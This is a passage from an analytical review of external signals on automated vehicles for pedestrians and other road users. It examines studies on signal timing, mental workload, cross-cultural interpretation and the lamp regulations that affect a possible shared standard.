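How early a signal should appear depends on its form. Bazilinskyy and colleagues lit their displays either 50 metres away, just over a second before the car began to brake, or 35 metres away, as braking began. Overall the difference was small, but the word WALK persuaded more people when it appeared at 35 metres, presumably because they could not read it at 50 and paid less attention to it when it lit up that far away. A red bar worked from 50 metres because people only needed to see its colour.

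A standard has to fix the event that turns the signal on. If one maker lights the signal when the car plans to stop and another only once the car is slowing, the same lamp means different things on different cars. A pedestrian who has learned that it means a car is already slowing may trust it too much on a car that only plans to stop. The standard also has to fix the event that turns the signal off, because a yielding signal that stays lit until the wheels turn doesn't warn someone about to step out that the car is about to move.

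### Who is being addressed

Most signals are visible to everyone in front of the car. When a car lights its yielding signal for a pedestrian, a driver waiting to turn across its path or a cyclist further along may also think the car is yielding to them. Several company patents describe displays that address one person by showing different messages in different directions, but only 13 of the publications that Tran and colleagues analysed examine whether this works.

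Research has also concentrated on pedestrians, who appear in 424 of the publications, compared with 73 for drivers and 51 for cyclists. Freight vehicles are the subject of only 28. A signal that has passed every test at a pedestrian crossing may still confuse a lorry driver. Until someone shows that signals can be aimed reliably, a standard should allow in the common layer only messages that are true for everybody who can see them. This rule would allow "This car is stopping" if the car is going to come to a standstill, but not "After you".

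### Fit with the lamps already on the car

New signals have to work alongside headlights, turn signals and brake lights, and the rules for those lamps protect them from interference. Front brake lights are a difficult case. People already know what brake lights mean, but designers have proposed both green front lights, to tell the pedestrian to go, and red ones, to match the back of the car. Either kind would sit next to headlights that may be many times brighter.

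A standard must ensure that people can see a turn signal when an eHMI is lit at the same time, because every road user relies on turn signals. Japan's proposal to switch off the marker lamp on the side where the turn signal is flashing would do this for one lamp. Without a general rule, each maker would decide how close a pulsing white strip could come to a flashing amber turn signal.

### Scoring whole designs

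Choosing the features separately may still produce a poor signal. The 223 questions with which Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon score whole designs fall into seven categories: ease of standardisation, cost, accessibility, ease of understanding, range of information, position and readability. Each category gives up to 10 points, and the total becomes a percentage. Vehicle movement alone ranked highest:

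| Design | Total score | Score without cost and standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle movement alone | 50.3% | 30.4% |
| Text on the bumper | 46.2% | 32.8% |
| Front brake lights | 45.5% | 24.5% |
| Smile on the bumper | 45.0% | 28.9% |
| Sweeping light bar | 41.4% | 29.0% |

Movement ranked first largely because it adds no cost and needs almost no standardising. The last column recalculates the percentages without those two categories, using only the five that concern what road users can see and understand. Text then ranks first by a small margin.

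Neither column is a good guide to what to build. Many of the method's questions are unanswered, and each of those scores zero. Every design got less than 1 point out of 10 for ease of understanding because the researchers had data for adult pedestrians but none for children, older people, cyclists or drivers. All seven categories also count equally, so a saving on lamps can outweigh a gain in comprehension. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon acknowledge that the weights need more work. For now, the questionnaire is more useful for identifying missing experiments than for ranking designs.

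### Would free additions bring the variety back?

A common minimum has a weakness, which is that companies could still add signals of their own. The turn signal comparison hides this problem, because a sweeping turn signal and a blinking one mean the same thing. An added smile, slogan or pair of eyes has its own meaning, which people would have to learn or learn to ignore. If a vehicle shows several lights, pedestrians also have to find the useful one before they can read it. Companies have plenty of reasons to add such things. Tran and colleagues found concepts for delivery robots that would serve as moving billboards, and cars with displays for entertainment, the weather and personal messages.

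Supporters can reply that additions are harmless as long as they cannot be mistaken for the minimum. A standard could reserve the common signal's colour, pattern and position, as lamp rules reserve red for the back of the car. It could also require every addition to go dark while the common signal is lit, and forbid any that contradicts it. A pedestrian who knew only the common signal would then miss nothing essential. This reply works for additions made for style or advertising, but only if regulators enforce the rules better than China enforced its limits on lamp colours.

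The reply fails if the minimum is too small. Tran and colleagues are inconsistent about what it should contain. They advise designers to use a basic layer that shows both automation status and intent, but their advice to regulators mentions parameters for automation markers. If the basic layer is only a marker lamp, each maker can design its own yielding signal, and a pedestrian between two cars from different makers still has to learn two codes.

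Regulators could avoid this problem with a conditional rule, like the one in the UN's September 2026 draft for marker lamps. No maker would have to fit a yielding signal, but any maker that did would have to use the common colour, pattern and timing. Regulators could adopt such a rule before settling whether cars need yielding signals, but they would first have to choose the colour, pattern and timing, and the research on those is still thin.

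## Do shared signals reduce mental effort? What the experiments show

The arguments for a full signal code and for a common minimum both rely on the claim that pedestrians need less mental effort when automated vehicles use the same signals. This claim combines three predictions: a car with a signal takes less effort to read than one without, a learned signal takes less effort than a new one, and a street where every car uses one code takes less effort than one where each maker has its own.

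Some of these predictions could be wrong even if others are right. A light might be better than no light even if every maker's light is different, and people might learn five codes so easily that a shared code would help them little. Researchers have often compared signals with no signal, but they have studied learning much less. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing one code with several, the comparison that matters most for a standard.

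### Measuring effort

Many of these studies use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire people fill in after a task. They rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did, usually on scales from 0 to 100. The questionnaire is easy to use, but someone who liked a display may also rate the crossing as easier. Other researchers record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), measure the pupils, which widen with effort, or give people a second task and see whether they do worse.

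Rouchitsas (2025) argues in *A Framework for Disentangling Efficiency from Effectiveness in External HMI Evaluation Procedures* that researchers should test whether people understand a signal separately from how much effort they need to read it. To test understanding, researchers should leave the signal unexplained, give people unlimited time and count mistakes. To test effort, they should explain the signal first, set a tight time limit, and measure reaction times and workload. If a study mixes the two methods, a person may answer slowly because they don't understand the signal or because they know its meaning but take a while to make out the display.

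The argument that shared signals reduce mental effort is mainly about signals people already know, so testing it requires measuring effort. But in most of these experiments, people had first seen or heard of the signal only minutes or days earlier.

### A signal against no signal

Of the studies covered by *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), 18 (58%) compared cars with and without an eHMI. Participants said they preferred cars with a signal, and they were more willing to cross when a car signalled that it would yield. But willingness to cross is a poor measure of mental effort, because someone who steps out sooner may have needed less thought or taken less care.

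*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a signal reduces mental effort. In virtual reality, forty people walked across a two-lane road, drove through a junction and cycled past a turning car. In half of the trials, the automated vehicle had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed slowly when the vehicle was going to give way. The researchers also added bystanders in some trials and someone crossing the participant's path in others.

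On a scale from 1 to 20, participants rated mental demand at 10.2 without the light and 7.8 with it. The reduction did not differ significantly between drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with the light, but cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later, and pedestrians' timing did not change reliably. The light seems to have made the pedestrians' decision feel easier without making it faster.

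The conditions that Colley and colleagues tested favoured the light. The car always gave way, so the light was never wrong. The paper states that nobody explained the signal, but the introductory text in its appendix told participants that the strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. The result is therefore little evidence of whether people would understand the light without being told what it meant. Before the trials without the light, participants read that the cars would not communicate through a display, which may have made those crossings feel as if something was missing.

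Effort fell less clearly on a busier street. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, had 32 people cross a two-way road in virtual reality. Automated and human-driven cars approached at up to 50 km/h, and the nearest automated car always stopped. Each person crossed under three set-ups:

- no signals
- separate signals, with a light band on each automated car and a green zebra crossing that each car projected onto the road once it had stopped
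- linked signals, with one car projecting a crossing on behalf of the others, in red while the second lane was unsafe and in green once both lanes were safe

| | No signals | Separate signals | Linked signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean workload (0 to 100) | 40.4 | 33.1 | 37.6 |
| Mean time before stepping out | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 12.2 s |
| Collisions in 96 trials | 7 | 10 | 12 |

The workload differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). If the three set-ups demanded the same effort, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in 18. A modest benefit is therefore still possible. The collision counts point in the opposite direction, and chance could easily explain those too. But three of the collisions with separate signals involved people who thought the green crossing made the whole street safe, when it covered only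 one lane, so signals that make crossing easier may not make it safer.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Tran and colleagues cite Holländer and colleagues (2022), who tested a similar projected crossing on a similar street and found that workload was about the same with and without it. Other researchers found that a blinking light band or a smiling face reduced workload. Two-way traffic may explain the difference, because a pedestrian still has to watch the second lane whatever the nearest car displays.

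Brain measurements support the signals less than questionnaires do. *Optimizing external human-machine interfaces for pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions through mental workload analysis* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Nottingham's China campus, describes EEG experiments in which people watched videos of lines of vehicles whose signals warned pedestrians how risky it was to cross. Mental workload did not fall even when every vehicle displayed a warning. The finding may not apply to simpler signals, such as a light that means the vehicle is stopping, or to real streets, where pedestrians have traffic to avoid.

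Pupil size has been a less informative measure. Reiff (2020), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles*, reports pupil measurements from the Delft experiment on WALK, BRAKING and similar texts. When people answered, their pupils were equally wide whichever text they had read, and whether or not they were holding digits in memory. Remembering five digits takes some effort, so pupil size at that moment was probably not sensitive enough to detect a difference between two words.

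### Can people read a signal while their mind is busy?

Weiß, Eisele and Petzoldt (2022), in *External Human-Machine-Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, tested the reverse question, whether mental load makes signals harder to understand. In their online experiment, 85 people aged 18 to 78 saw still pictures of a car with one of six icons on its grille and pressed a key to say whether they could cross. Before some of the pictures, they memorised the positions of three or six dots on a grid, which they had to recall afterwards. The researchers used positions because pedestrians also have to keep track of where things are.

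Three of the icons meant the car was yielding, and the other three were crossed-out versions that meant it was not. The clarity score works like the agreement score in the Delft experiment, so 0% means an even split.

| Icon's viewpoint | Clarity, yielding | Clarity, not yielding | Response time, yielding | Response time, not yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ("you can cross") | 95% | 93% | 1.7 s | 2.0 s |
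| Vehicle ("I intend to yield") | 51% | 40% | 2.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Either | 22% | 17% | 2.3 s | 3.0 s |

A score of 51% means that about three in four people gave the same answer. People also took 0.9 seconds longer to answer for the vehicle-centred yielding icon than for the pedestrian-centred one, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 12 metres in that time.

The memory task had no significant effect on clarity. People answered in 2.4 seconds when they had three or six dots to remember and in 2.6 seconds when they had none, though the difference could be chance. Weiß and colleagues conclude that cognitive load should not be a central concern in eHMI design.

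That conclusion goes too far. The experiment shows that people holding something in memory can still read a large icon in a still picture, but not whether an icon frees any attention for the rest of the street. The memory task also left people's eyes free, while a pedestrian has to watch several things at once, and Wickens's theory predicts the most interference in that situation. Weiß and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of doing several visual tasks at once.

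### A learned signal against a new one

In virtual reality, De Clercq and colleagues compared the word WALK with three wordless signals: front brake lights, a sweeping light and a smile. They found that any signal did better than none, but only the text appeared to need no learning.

This result fits the idea that earlier learning saves effort, since the participants could already read. It also fits the point that lights need a common code more than text does. But De Clercq and colleagues measured how safe people felt rather than how hard they had to think.

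People also get better at reading signals with practice, as Hochman and colleagues found in their simulated crossings. Tran and colleagues summarise a longer study by Faas and colleagues (2020), in which participants learned what the signals meant and experienced them in a first session. At later sessions, seven to nine days apart, the researchers tested participants' memory and corrected any mistakes before continuing. The signals' benefits for acceptance and user experience lasted, and their benefits for trust and reliance may have grown.

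Those results are about attitudes, and people can trust a signal more without reading it any faster. The corrections also make the learning look easier than it would be on a street, where nobody tells pedestrians that they have misread a car's signal.

Mental effort has not clearly fallen with practice in the newer experiments. Colley and colleagues found no significant trend in mental demand, or in any of their other measures, over each participant's 18 trials. One participant did describe having to learn what the vehicle meant before the encounters became easier. The introductory text may already have taught most participants the signal's only meaning, leaving little for practice to improve.

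Explanation alone did not help much in the linked-signal experiment. Three days beforehand, all 32 participants received an email about the light band, and half also received an explanation of how the linked signals worked. The two halves reported similar workload, and the explanation did not significantly change how the three set-ups compared. The half with the extra explanation rated the vehicles as less predictable overall. Eight of those 16 people still found the red crossing confusing after reading what it meant, apparently because they were used to treating red as "stop".

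All of these experiments are far too short to test the effect the cognitive-economy argument relies on. Shiffrin and Schneider's trainees needed hundreds of trials. Participants in Colley and colleagues' experiment each saw the light band in nine trials, and those in the linked-signal experiment each saw the signals in six. Someone who sees two automated vehicles a day would have that much practice within a week. In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues call for long-term studies of how people's perceptions and habits change. Until researchers run them, the claim that eHMIs become effortless rests mostly on 1970s experiments in which people searched for letters on a screen.

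### Several vehicles at once

The benefit of a signal can disappear when a second car has one too. In their two-lane experiment, Ye and colleagues also measured waiting times and gave people the NASA questionnaire after each crossing. The table shows the results for each combination of signals. The last column converts the coefficients of the study's statistical model into percentage differences in workload.

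| Text in the near lane | Text in the far lane | Mean wait before crossing | Workload compared with no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.7 s | |
| Vehicle-centred | None | 8.9 s | 30% lower |
| Pedestrian-centred | None | 7.6 s | 36% lower |
| None | Vehicle-centred | 9.5 s | 24% lower |
| None | Pedestrian-centred | 9.1 s | 17% lower |
| Vehicle-centred | Vehicle-centred | 15.0 s | 14% higher |
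| Pedestrian-centred | Pedestrian-centred | 13.6 s | 16% higher |
| Vehicle-centred | Pedestrian-centred | 14.2 s | 10% higher |
| Pedestrian-centred | Vehicle-centred | 13.4 s | 14% higher |

Compared with no text, people waited less and reported less effort when there was text in one lane, but waited longer and reported more effort when there was text in both. Ye and colleagues treat the longer waits as a sign of mental load, though caution could also explain them. The questionnaire results make mental load more plausible.

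The last four rows come closest in these experiments to comparing matching and mixed signals. If mixing signals added mental effort, the two mixed rows should show the highest workload, but their workload is no higher than that of the matching rows. However, both kinds of text used plain words and one colour, so people had no code to learn. Only one lane ever gave way, so the two displays never described the same behaviour. If both lanes had been stopping and showing the same text, the signals might have been easier to read. The experiment therefore gives no sign that mixing viewpoints adds mental effort, but it cannot show whether mixing different makers' light patterns would.

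Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested several vehicles that all used the same signal in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*. Eighteen people walked through a virtual campus space without separate lanes, among small automated vehicles moving at up to 10 km/h. Each vehicle projected its path for the next three seconds onto the ground in cyan. Workload was significantly lower with the projections than without them. This is more encouraging than the result for cars showing text in two lanes of traffic. Pedestrians at walking pace may also gain more from seeing where a vehicle will go than from a message that it is braking.

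Even when every vehicle used the same code, seven of the 18 participants struggled to tell when vehicles were stopping or slowing if several projections changed at once. Workload was lower with a single vehicle than with several sharing a code. Yue and colleagues did not test a single vehicle without a projection, so they cannot separate the effect of fewer projections from the effect of fewer vehicles.

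A pedestrian may also meet some cars with signals and others without. When only half of the vehicles in Yang's EEG experiments had warnings, workload rose. In those mixed lines of vehicles, workload was higher when warnings appeared only for medium and high risk than when they also appeared for low risk, probably because a car with no warning could have been either low-risk or unequipped.

This matters for a standard because human-driven cars will share the road with automated ones for decades. Making every eHMI identical would not remove the difference between cars that have one and cars that don't. An optional standard would also leave some automated vehicles without an eHMI.

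Yang also tested the warnings in augmented reality, which adds information to the wearer's view of the street. In a virtual-reality experiment, these warnings lowered workload whether all or only half of the vehicles had them. Such a display could in principle show a pedestrian the same signals for every manufacturer's vehicles, but only if the pedestrian wore it.

Linking cars so that one signals for the others could also reduce what pedestrians have to read. Makers would have to agree on more than they would for a shared lamp, because their cars would need a common way to exchange information. In the linked-signal experiment, linking did not reduce workload compared with separate signals. The linked design replaced several crossings with one, but it also added new signals, including a red crossing and a Wi-Fi symbol that many participants who were not given the extra explanation did not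 understand.

### One code for all road users, and the missing test

The light band in Colley and colleagues' experiment was a shared signal in another sense, because pedestrians, drivers and cyclists all saw the same one. It lowered mental demand across the three roles, and the researchers argue that this strengthens the case for universal standards. The finding suggests that makers need not design a separate yielding signal for each kind of road user. But the researchers did not compare the band with signals designed for each role, so a specialised signal might have worked better for cyclists, who reported more mental demand than pedestrians.

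The experiment also used only one kind of light, so it could not show what happens when manufacturers choose different ones. One participant said, unprompted, "The signals should be the same for all autonomous vehicles". That is a reasonable opinion, but the participant had just learned one signal and had not tried to learn a second.

The claim that differing codes would overload people came before the evidence for it. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2023) reviewed 54 papers on what happens to eHMIs when streets get busier. Fifteen of them raised information overload, and makers' differing designs are one possible cause. The review lists 16 experiments with several vehicles or pedestrians. Nine of these had more than one vehicle, but the review does not describe any of them as comparing one shared code with several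 makers' codes.

An earlier test cited in the review shows that extra signals can be a burden even when they agree. Mahadevan and colleagues (2018) combined lights on the street, a printed hand on the vehicle and a sound from the pedestrian's phone. Participants found the combination confusing and slow because they waited for every signal to indicate that they could go. The signals all belonged to one system, so the result doesn't show what happens when different makers' signals disagree.

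A direct test would keep the street, the number of cars and their movements the same, and change only whether the cars share a code. Participants would need to learn every code first, as Rouchitsas recommends for tests of effort. The test would also need to separate cases where makers use different signals for the same meaning from cases where they use the same signal for different meanings, because practice should help only with the first.

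Without that test, nobody can say how much effort a shared code would save, but the experiments with several vehicles suggest that the saving would be limited. Some of the effort comes from reading more than one display, even when the displays are identical, as they were in Yue and colleagues' experiment. A standard can remove only the effort caused by differences between codes. If it also persuades more makers to fit signals, pedestrians could face more displays at once.

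### From the headset to the street

Most of the people in these experiments were young and had good eyesight or glasses. Participants were 20 to 28 in Ye and colleagues' experiment, 21 to 30 in Colley and colleagues', and 18 to 34 in Yue and colleagues'. In the linked-signal experiment, 28 of the 32 were under 35. None of the four experiments included children or older people, who may find a busy crossing harder. A signal might save these groups more effort, or it might give them too much to look at.

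Virtual reality also distorts the task. Tran and colleagues asked participants about the 29 collisions in the linked-signal experiment. In 13 of them, the participant had misjudged the distance or the time needed to cross, partly because of the limits of the simulation. The workload ratings come from the same simulation, so some of the effort people reported may have gone into coping with the headset.

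Experiments with real vehicles have other restrictions. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) describes a repeated-exposure experiment with a car that drove itself. For safety, participants had to stay at least three metres from its lane, and a researcher on board pressed a button to record each decision to cross. Participants could judge a real car's size and speed, but they did not have to step in front of it.

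The biggest difference between these experiments and a real street may be how much attention people pay to the displays. Participants in the virtual-reality studies knew that some cars would have displays, and some had just read what those displays meant. In Nottingham, where nobody had warned pedestrians about the test, most of those waiting to cross did not notice the display in time. Colley and colleagues measured a reduction of about a quarter in mental demand, but that result applies to people who already know to look for the light.

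## Can one signal serve every country?

A shared code would save people the most learning if it were the same in every country and on every make of car. A pedestrian from Munich could then understand a robotaxi's signals on the first day of a visit to Shanghai. But people in the two cities may interpret the same signal differently, they have different habits on the road, and their countries have different laws about vehicle lamps. Testing can show whether a signal means the same thing to both groups, and governments can change their laws, but a standard cannot make road habits the same.

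### How people in different countries read signals

Researchers have rarely compared countries. Tran and colleagues found that only 10 of the 563 publications mainly about eHMIs focus on culture. More than half of the 563 have a first author based in Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom or Sweden, so findings about pedestrians may describe only northern Europeans.

The most detailed comparison is Wesseling's (2025) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*. Volkswagen printed it with a note that the conclusions are not necessarily the company's own. The research began with an online survey of 251 people in China, 239 in Germany and 220 in the United States, who watched videos of seven ways for a car to communicate and rated each from 1 to 7. A display on the front of the car got the highest usability ratings in all three countries. A car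 that exaggerated the dip of its nose under braking got the lowest ratings overall.

The three groups also agreed about viewpoint. Wesseling asked whether a car should report its own behaviour ("I brake, I see you") or advise other people ("You can cross"), and 58% of respondents in China, 61% in the United States and 63% in Germany chose the car's own behaviour. In the thesis's survey chapter, Wesseling calls such reports "egocentric", the reverse of the usual meaning, and the summary then presents the result as support for messages from the road user's point of view, although the answers support vehicle-centred messages. However, the survey measured only what people say they would like, and the experiments on reading speed favoured messages that address the pedestrian.

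Participants agreed less on how much a car should communicate. Chinese participants wanted more information overall, and the car's speed was among the things they valued most. German and American participants cared less about speed than about most other information.

Wesseling then ran a virtual-reality study with 30 people in China and 29 in Germany. Each group saw streets and traffic modelled on its own country. Participants crossed the road in front of a car that gave way, and in a separate task they decided as drivers when to pull out at a junction. The car had one of six signals or none. After each encounter, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it "communicates in an intuitive manner". The table averages the ratings from the two tasks.

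| Signal | Chinese participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic symbol | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Face that starts to smile | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Coloured light strip | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Falling tones | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Rising tones | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| White light strip | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| No signal | 5.3 | 2.8 |

Wesseling concludes that symbols are the best foundation for a worldwide signal, with faces as a further option in China. The German ratings support this strongly, but the Chinese ratings differ little between signals, and none scored significantly higher than no signal. In China, a car that displayed nothing still got 5.3 out of 7 for communicating intuitively, which looks more like politeness or a habit of agreeing than understanding, a possibility Wesseling also raises. The experiment gives no reason to avoid symbols in China, but it doesn't show that they help there.

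It also can't show that symbols work better than text. Wesseling left text out because words do not cross language barriers and are hard for people with dyslexia or limited literacy. Those are good reasons to doubt text, but a car could display the local language, which would serve everyone except visitors and people who cannot read. People can also learn a foreign word as if it were a symbol, as drivers across Europe who speak no English have done with STOP signs.

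Some of the symbol's success may be due to its colour. Pedestrians saw a white figure turn into a green walking one, and green made a large difference even without a symbol. German pedestrians rated a green light strip 4.9 and a white one 2.2. Pedestrian lights in China and Germany show a green figure for "walk", but American ones show a white figure, with an orange hand for "don't walk". Wesseling ran the virtual-reality experiments only in China and Germany, where the green figure is familiar.

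A green walking figure is also an instruction, so it has the same fault as the word WALK. Symbols that describe the car's intention avoid this, but people in an online experiment by Weiß and colleagues found them much harder to read.

### Familiar symbols against designs meant to need no learning

If people in every country share some instincts, designers might use those instead of learned symbols. Wesseling's next experiment tested this idea with 35 people in China and 42 in Germany. One design was a cluster of dots that moved in the same direction as the pedestrian, because people everywhere tend to see things that move together as belonging together. Another was a face with eyes and a growing smile. The other three drew on what people already know from traffic: signs (the walking figure, or an arrow for drivers), patterns copied from road markings such as zebra crossings, and a sweeping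 light like an extended turn signal.

The table shows the same rating for intuitive communication, averaged over both countries.

| Design | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Road markings | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Smiling face | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Sweeping light | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Moving dots | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| No signal | 4.7 | 5.1 |

Drivers rated the dots, which were meant to be the most universal design, well below no signal. Participants in both countries ranked signs first, road markings second, the face third and no signal last. Signs also took little extra attention. Pedestrians faced the car for 6.1 seconds when it showed a sign, 6.0 seconds when it showed nothing and 6.8 seconds when it had the sweeping light. Wesseling measured this from head direction because the headset could not track eyes.

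People's choice of signal depended more on their role than on their nationality. German participants gave the road markings 6.2 as drivers and 4.3 as pedestrians. That 1.9-point difference within the same group is almost three times the overall gap between the Chinese and German ratings. A worldwide signal would have to work for both drivers and pedestrians on the same street before differences between countries became its main problem.

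The evidence on speed is harder to use. All five designs shortened drivers' decisions by 1.6 to 2 seconds in one country, and none did in the other. Wesseling names China as the country that benefited. But the text says Chinese drivers took 2.2 seconds longer to decide than Germans overall, while the table shows them deciding faster. One of the two must have the countries swapped, so a standards body cannot use the result to determine where signals save time.

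Both virtual-reality experiments were small, and 88% of the Germans in the one on familiar symbols were men. Participants rated how intuitive a signal felt, which doesn't measure whether they understood it. The experiments also compared only two countries, both with well-marked crossings and large car industries, so they can't show whether people in Lagos or Delhi would read the same signals differently.

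### What a flash or a slow approach means

Traffic customs vary within countries as well as between them. *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019) points out that driving norms differ greatly between New York, Shanghai and New Delhi, but also between New York and Boston. The informal signals that drivers invent vary the most, because no authority defines them.

Flashed headlights, for example, mean different things in different countries. In Britain, when an oncoming car flashes its headlights at a driver waiting to turn across the road, it usually means "go ahead", although the official Highway Code tells drivers to use a flash only to let others know they are there. In China and parts of southern Europe, it more often means "I am coming through". If the waiting driver learned to drive in Britain and the oncoming driver learned in China, the first may turn while the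 second keeps going, and they have a few seconds at most to notice the mistake.

A white light pulsing beside an automated car's headlights could cause the same mistake, and white is the most likely colour for a yielding signal. A standard could reduce the risk by forbidding short, bright white flashes at the front and requiring a slow pulse well away from the headlights.

Sound signals have the same problem, since a beep meant as a polite acknowledgment in one city could sound like a reprimand in another. Wesseling writes that drivers in India honk to announce their presence, while in Japan honking is rude except in an emergency. Chinese drivers also honk to nudge people along, but Germans keep the horn for urgent warnings. Tran and colleagues report that WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi company, uses an ordinary horn in line with local custom, and that Drive.ai worked on more socially acceptable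 honks.

Movement is a harder case because a car cannot avoid moving. Two imaginary towns, one quiet and one crowded, can illustrate this. In the quiet town, 60 of every 100 drivers stop for a waiting pedestrian, and 54 of those slow down early. Of the 40 who don't stop, only 6 slow down early. So 54 of the 60 drivers who slow down early, or 90%, stop.

In the crowded town, drivers slow down for everybody and then weave through. Of every 100 drivers, 20 stop, but most of those brake late and only 5 slow down early. Of the 80 who do not stop, 45 slow down early. So only 5 of the 50 cars that slow down early stop, or 10%. Slowing down early is a sign that pedestrians can go ahead in the quiet town, but in the crowded town it usually means the car will keep going.

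If an automated car that always brakes early and stops drove in both towns, people in the quiet town would interpret it correctly at once. People in the crowded town would wait until it had stopped completely, which wastes time but is safe. A visitor from the quiet town would be in more danger in the crowded town, because the human drivers around the automated car follow local custom.

The crowded town is also where an added signal would be most useful, since pedestrians there can learn so little from how cars move. Even a marker lamp might help, because pedestrians who knew that automated cars always stop after slowing early could use it to identify those cars. This would work only if every maker's system drove that way.

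A little evidence suggests that one braking pattern can work in countries with different driving customs. Wesseling cites research showing that Chinese drivers brake later and harder than Germans. In the experiment on familiar symbols, the car braked the same way for Chinese and German pedestrians, slowing from 50 km/h to a stop over 55 metres. The Chinese pedestrians looked towards it for 0.8 seconds less than the Germans did. Wesseling suggests that early braking may have been a clear cue to people used to late braking, or that they may have trusted the car more. Either way, the unfamiliar pattern did not seem to confuse them.

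Some researchers would rather have cars adapt to each region. *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), a virtual-reality study of how pedestrians interpret yielding cars, found that people trusted a car more when it yielded, especially when it did so quickly, and recommends that automated vehicles learn local driving customs. This would suit residents, but visitors would have to learn how the cars behave in each place, as they now do with human drivers. A regulator could reasonably let braking vary by region and keep the signal the same, provided the signal depends on what the car will do and not on how it brakes.

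### What existing laws allow

The American lamp rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108, limits lamps' colours and their activation patterns, meaning when they come on and whether they burn steadily or flash. Brake lamps, for example, must burn steadily. Canada's standard has the same number, CMVSS 108, and Tran and colleagues describe its restrictions in the same terms. But the two are separate laws, so if the United States allowed a new lamp, Canada would still have to decide for itself. A car could then cross from Detroit into Windsor with a signal that was legal only in the United States.

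These rules make an animated signal especially hard to standardise. If a worldwide standard required a pulsing strip, North American makers would have to leave it off or wait for each government there to approve it. The cyan lamps that NHTSA proposed in October 2026 burn steadily, so that proposal would not allow a pulsing light either.

UN Regulation No. 149 allows only white symbols in projected light, which rules out the green crossing from the linked-signal experiment and the cyan text that did best in the South Korean tests. Tran and colleagues note that the regulation does not specify the symbols' shapes. Two makers could therefore project different white symbols with the same meaning, or the same symbol with different meanings, though pedestrians need a consistent message more than a consistent colour.

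The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic may also limit where cars can use a turquoise lamp. It sets conditions for vehicles in international traffic, including the lamps they carry, and member countries must admit foreign vehicles that meet those conditions. The UN task force on marker lamps discussed input from Japan on whether turquoise lamps comply with the convention, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Neither Japan nor the United States has joined the treaty, but many of the European countries that would apply a UN lamp regulation have. If the lamp did not comply, one of those countries could still approve it for its own cars, but their drivers would have no guarantee of being able to use it abroad.

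WP.1, which oversees the convention, could settle the question by interpreting the text or by proposing an amendment, which would take longer. The UN draft's plan to switch the lamp off in countries that prohibit it avoids some of the conflict, but means the lamp would not be a worldwide signal.

Singapore's 2024 rules for trials of automated vehicles require distinctive lighting that shows when a vehicle is driving itself, according to Tran and colleagues. They also describe the rules more loosely, as a law that lets the authorities impose signalling requirements. Either way, the lamp's purpose is clear, and a blue-green marker lamp would probably satisfy it, but "distinctive" doesn't specify a colour. That can work for a small country with a few trial operators, which can check each vehicle individually, but a country with millions of cars needs a measurable limit.

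A signal that complied with all these rules could have few features. If projected, it could not rely on colour, and in North America it could not pulse without new permission. China's draft lamp standard would rule out words. A steady lamp on the vehicle is the easiest design to fit within all these rules, but even that needs a new rule in most places. The laws therefore make a mode signal easier to adopt than an intent signal, regardless of which one pedestrians would find more useful.

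### A new lamp or a familiar symbol

These differences are a convincing argument against using horns or flashed headlights as a signal for every country, and a partly convincing one against using braking. They are a weaker argument against signals designed from scratch. In the Delft experiments, Chinese and German participants disagreed about how good the signals were but mostly agreed on which were best.

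Others favor a new abstract light, because a familiar gesture has local meanings that a standard would have to displace. Shiffrin and Schneider's trainees did worse than beginners after the target and distractor letters swapped roles, so a new signal should be easier to teach than one that people already associate with a different meaning. Governments also have less reason to object to a new signal, since accepting it would not mean giving up one of their own.

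But a signal with no other meaning may still fail to convey the intended one. The white light strip, the most abstract light in Wesseling's comparison of six signals, did no better than no signal in either country. In the on-road test in *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians*, only 12.5% of the pedestrians who answered a questionnaire thought the signals were noticeable, and none knew what they meant. The paper calls for standard signals together with public education. Governments can easily agree on an abstract light, but each would then have to teach the public what it means.

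A signal that pedestrians don't recognise is at least safer than one they misunderstand. A pedestrian who doesn't recognise a light relies on the car's speed and distance, while one who takes it for permission to cross may step out. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* reports an argument by Weber and colleagues that a display may be unnecessary or even harmful where people could misunderstand it. By that test, a green walking figure is riskier than an unfamiliar lamp, even though far more people understand the figure.

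The better choice depends on the message. No country has a familiar symbol for "a computer is driving", so a mode signal has to be new, and an abstract lamp is a sensible choice. "I am stopping" is harder to signal, because the symbols people read most easily are instructions to walk, and an abstract light has to be taught. A standard could pair the two, with a common light everywhere and a local symbol or word beside it until people have learned the light. Wesseling similarly proposes using the same hardware in every country and adapting the message in software. Wesseling also recommends keeping brand styling out of the symbols, after a further survey found that the styling affected how well people recognised them.

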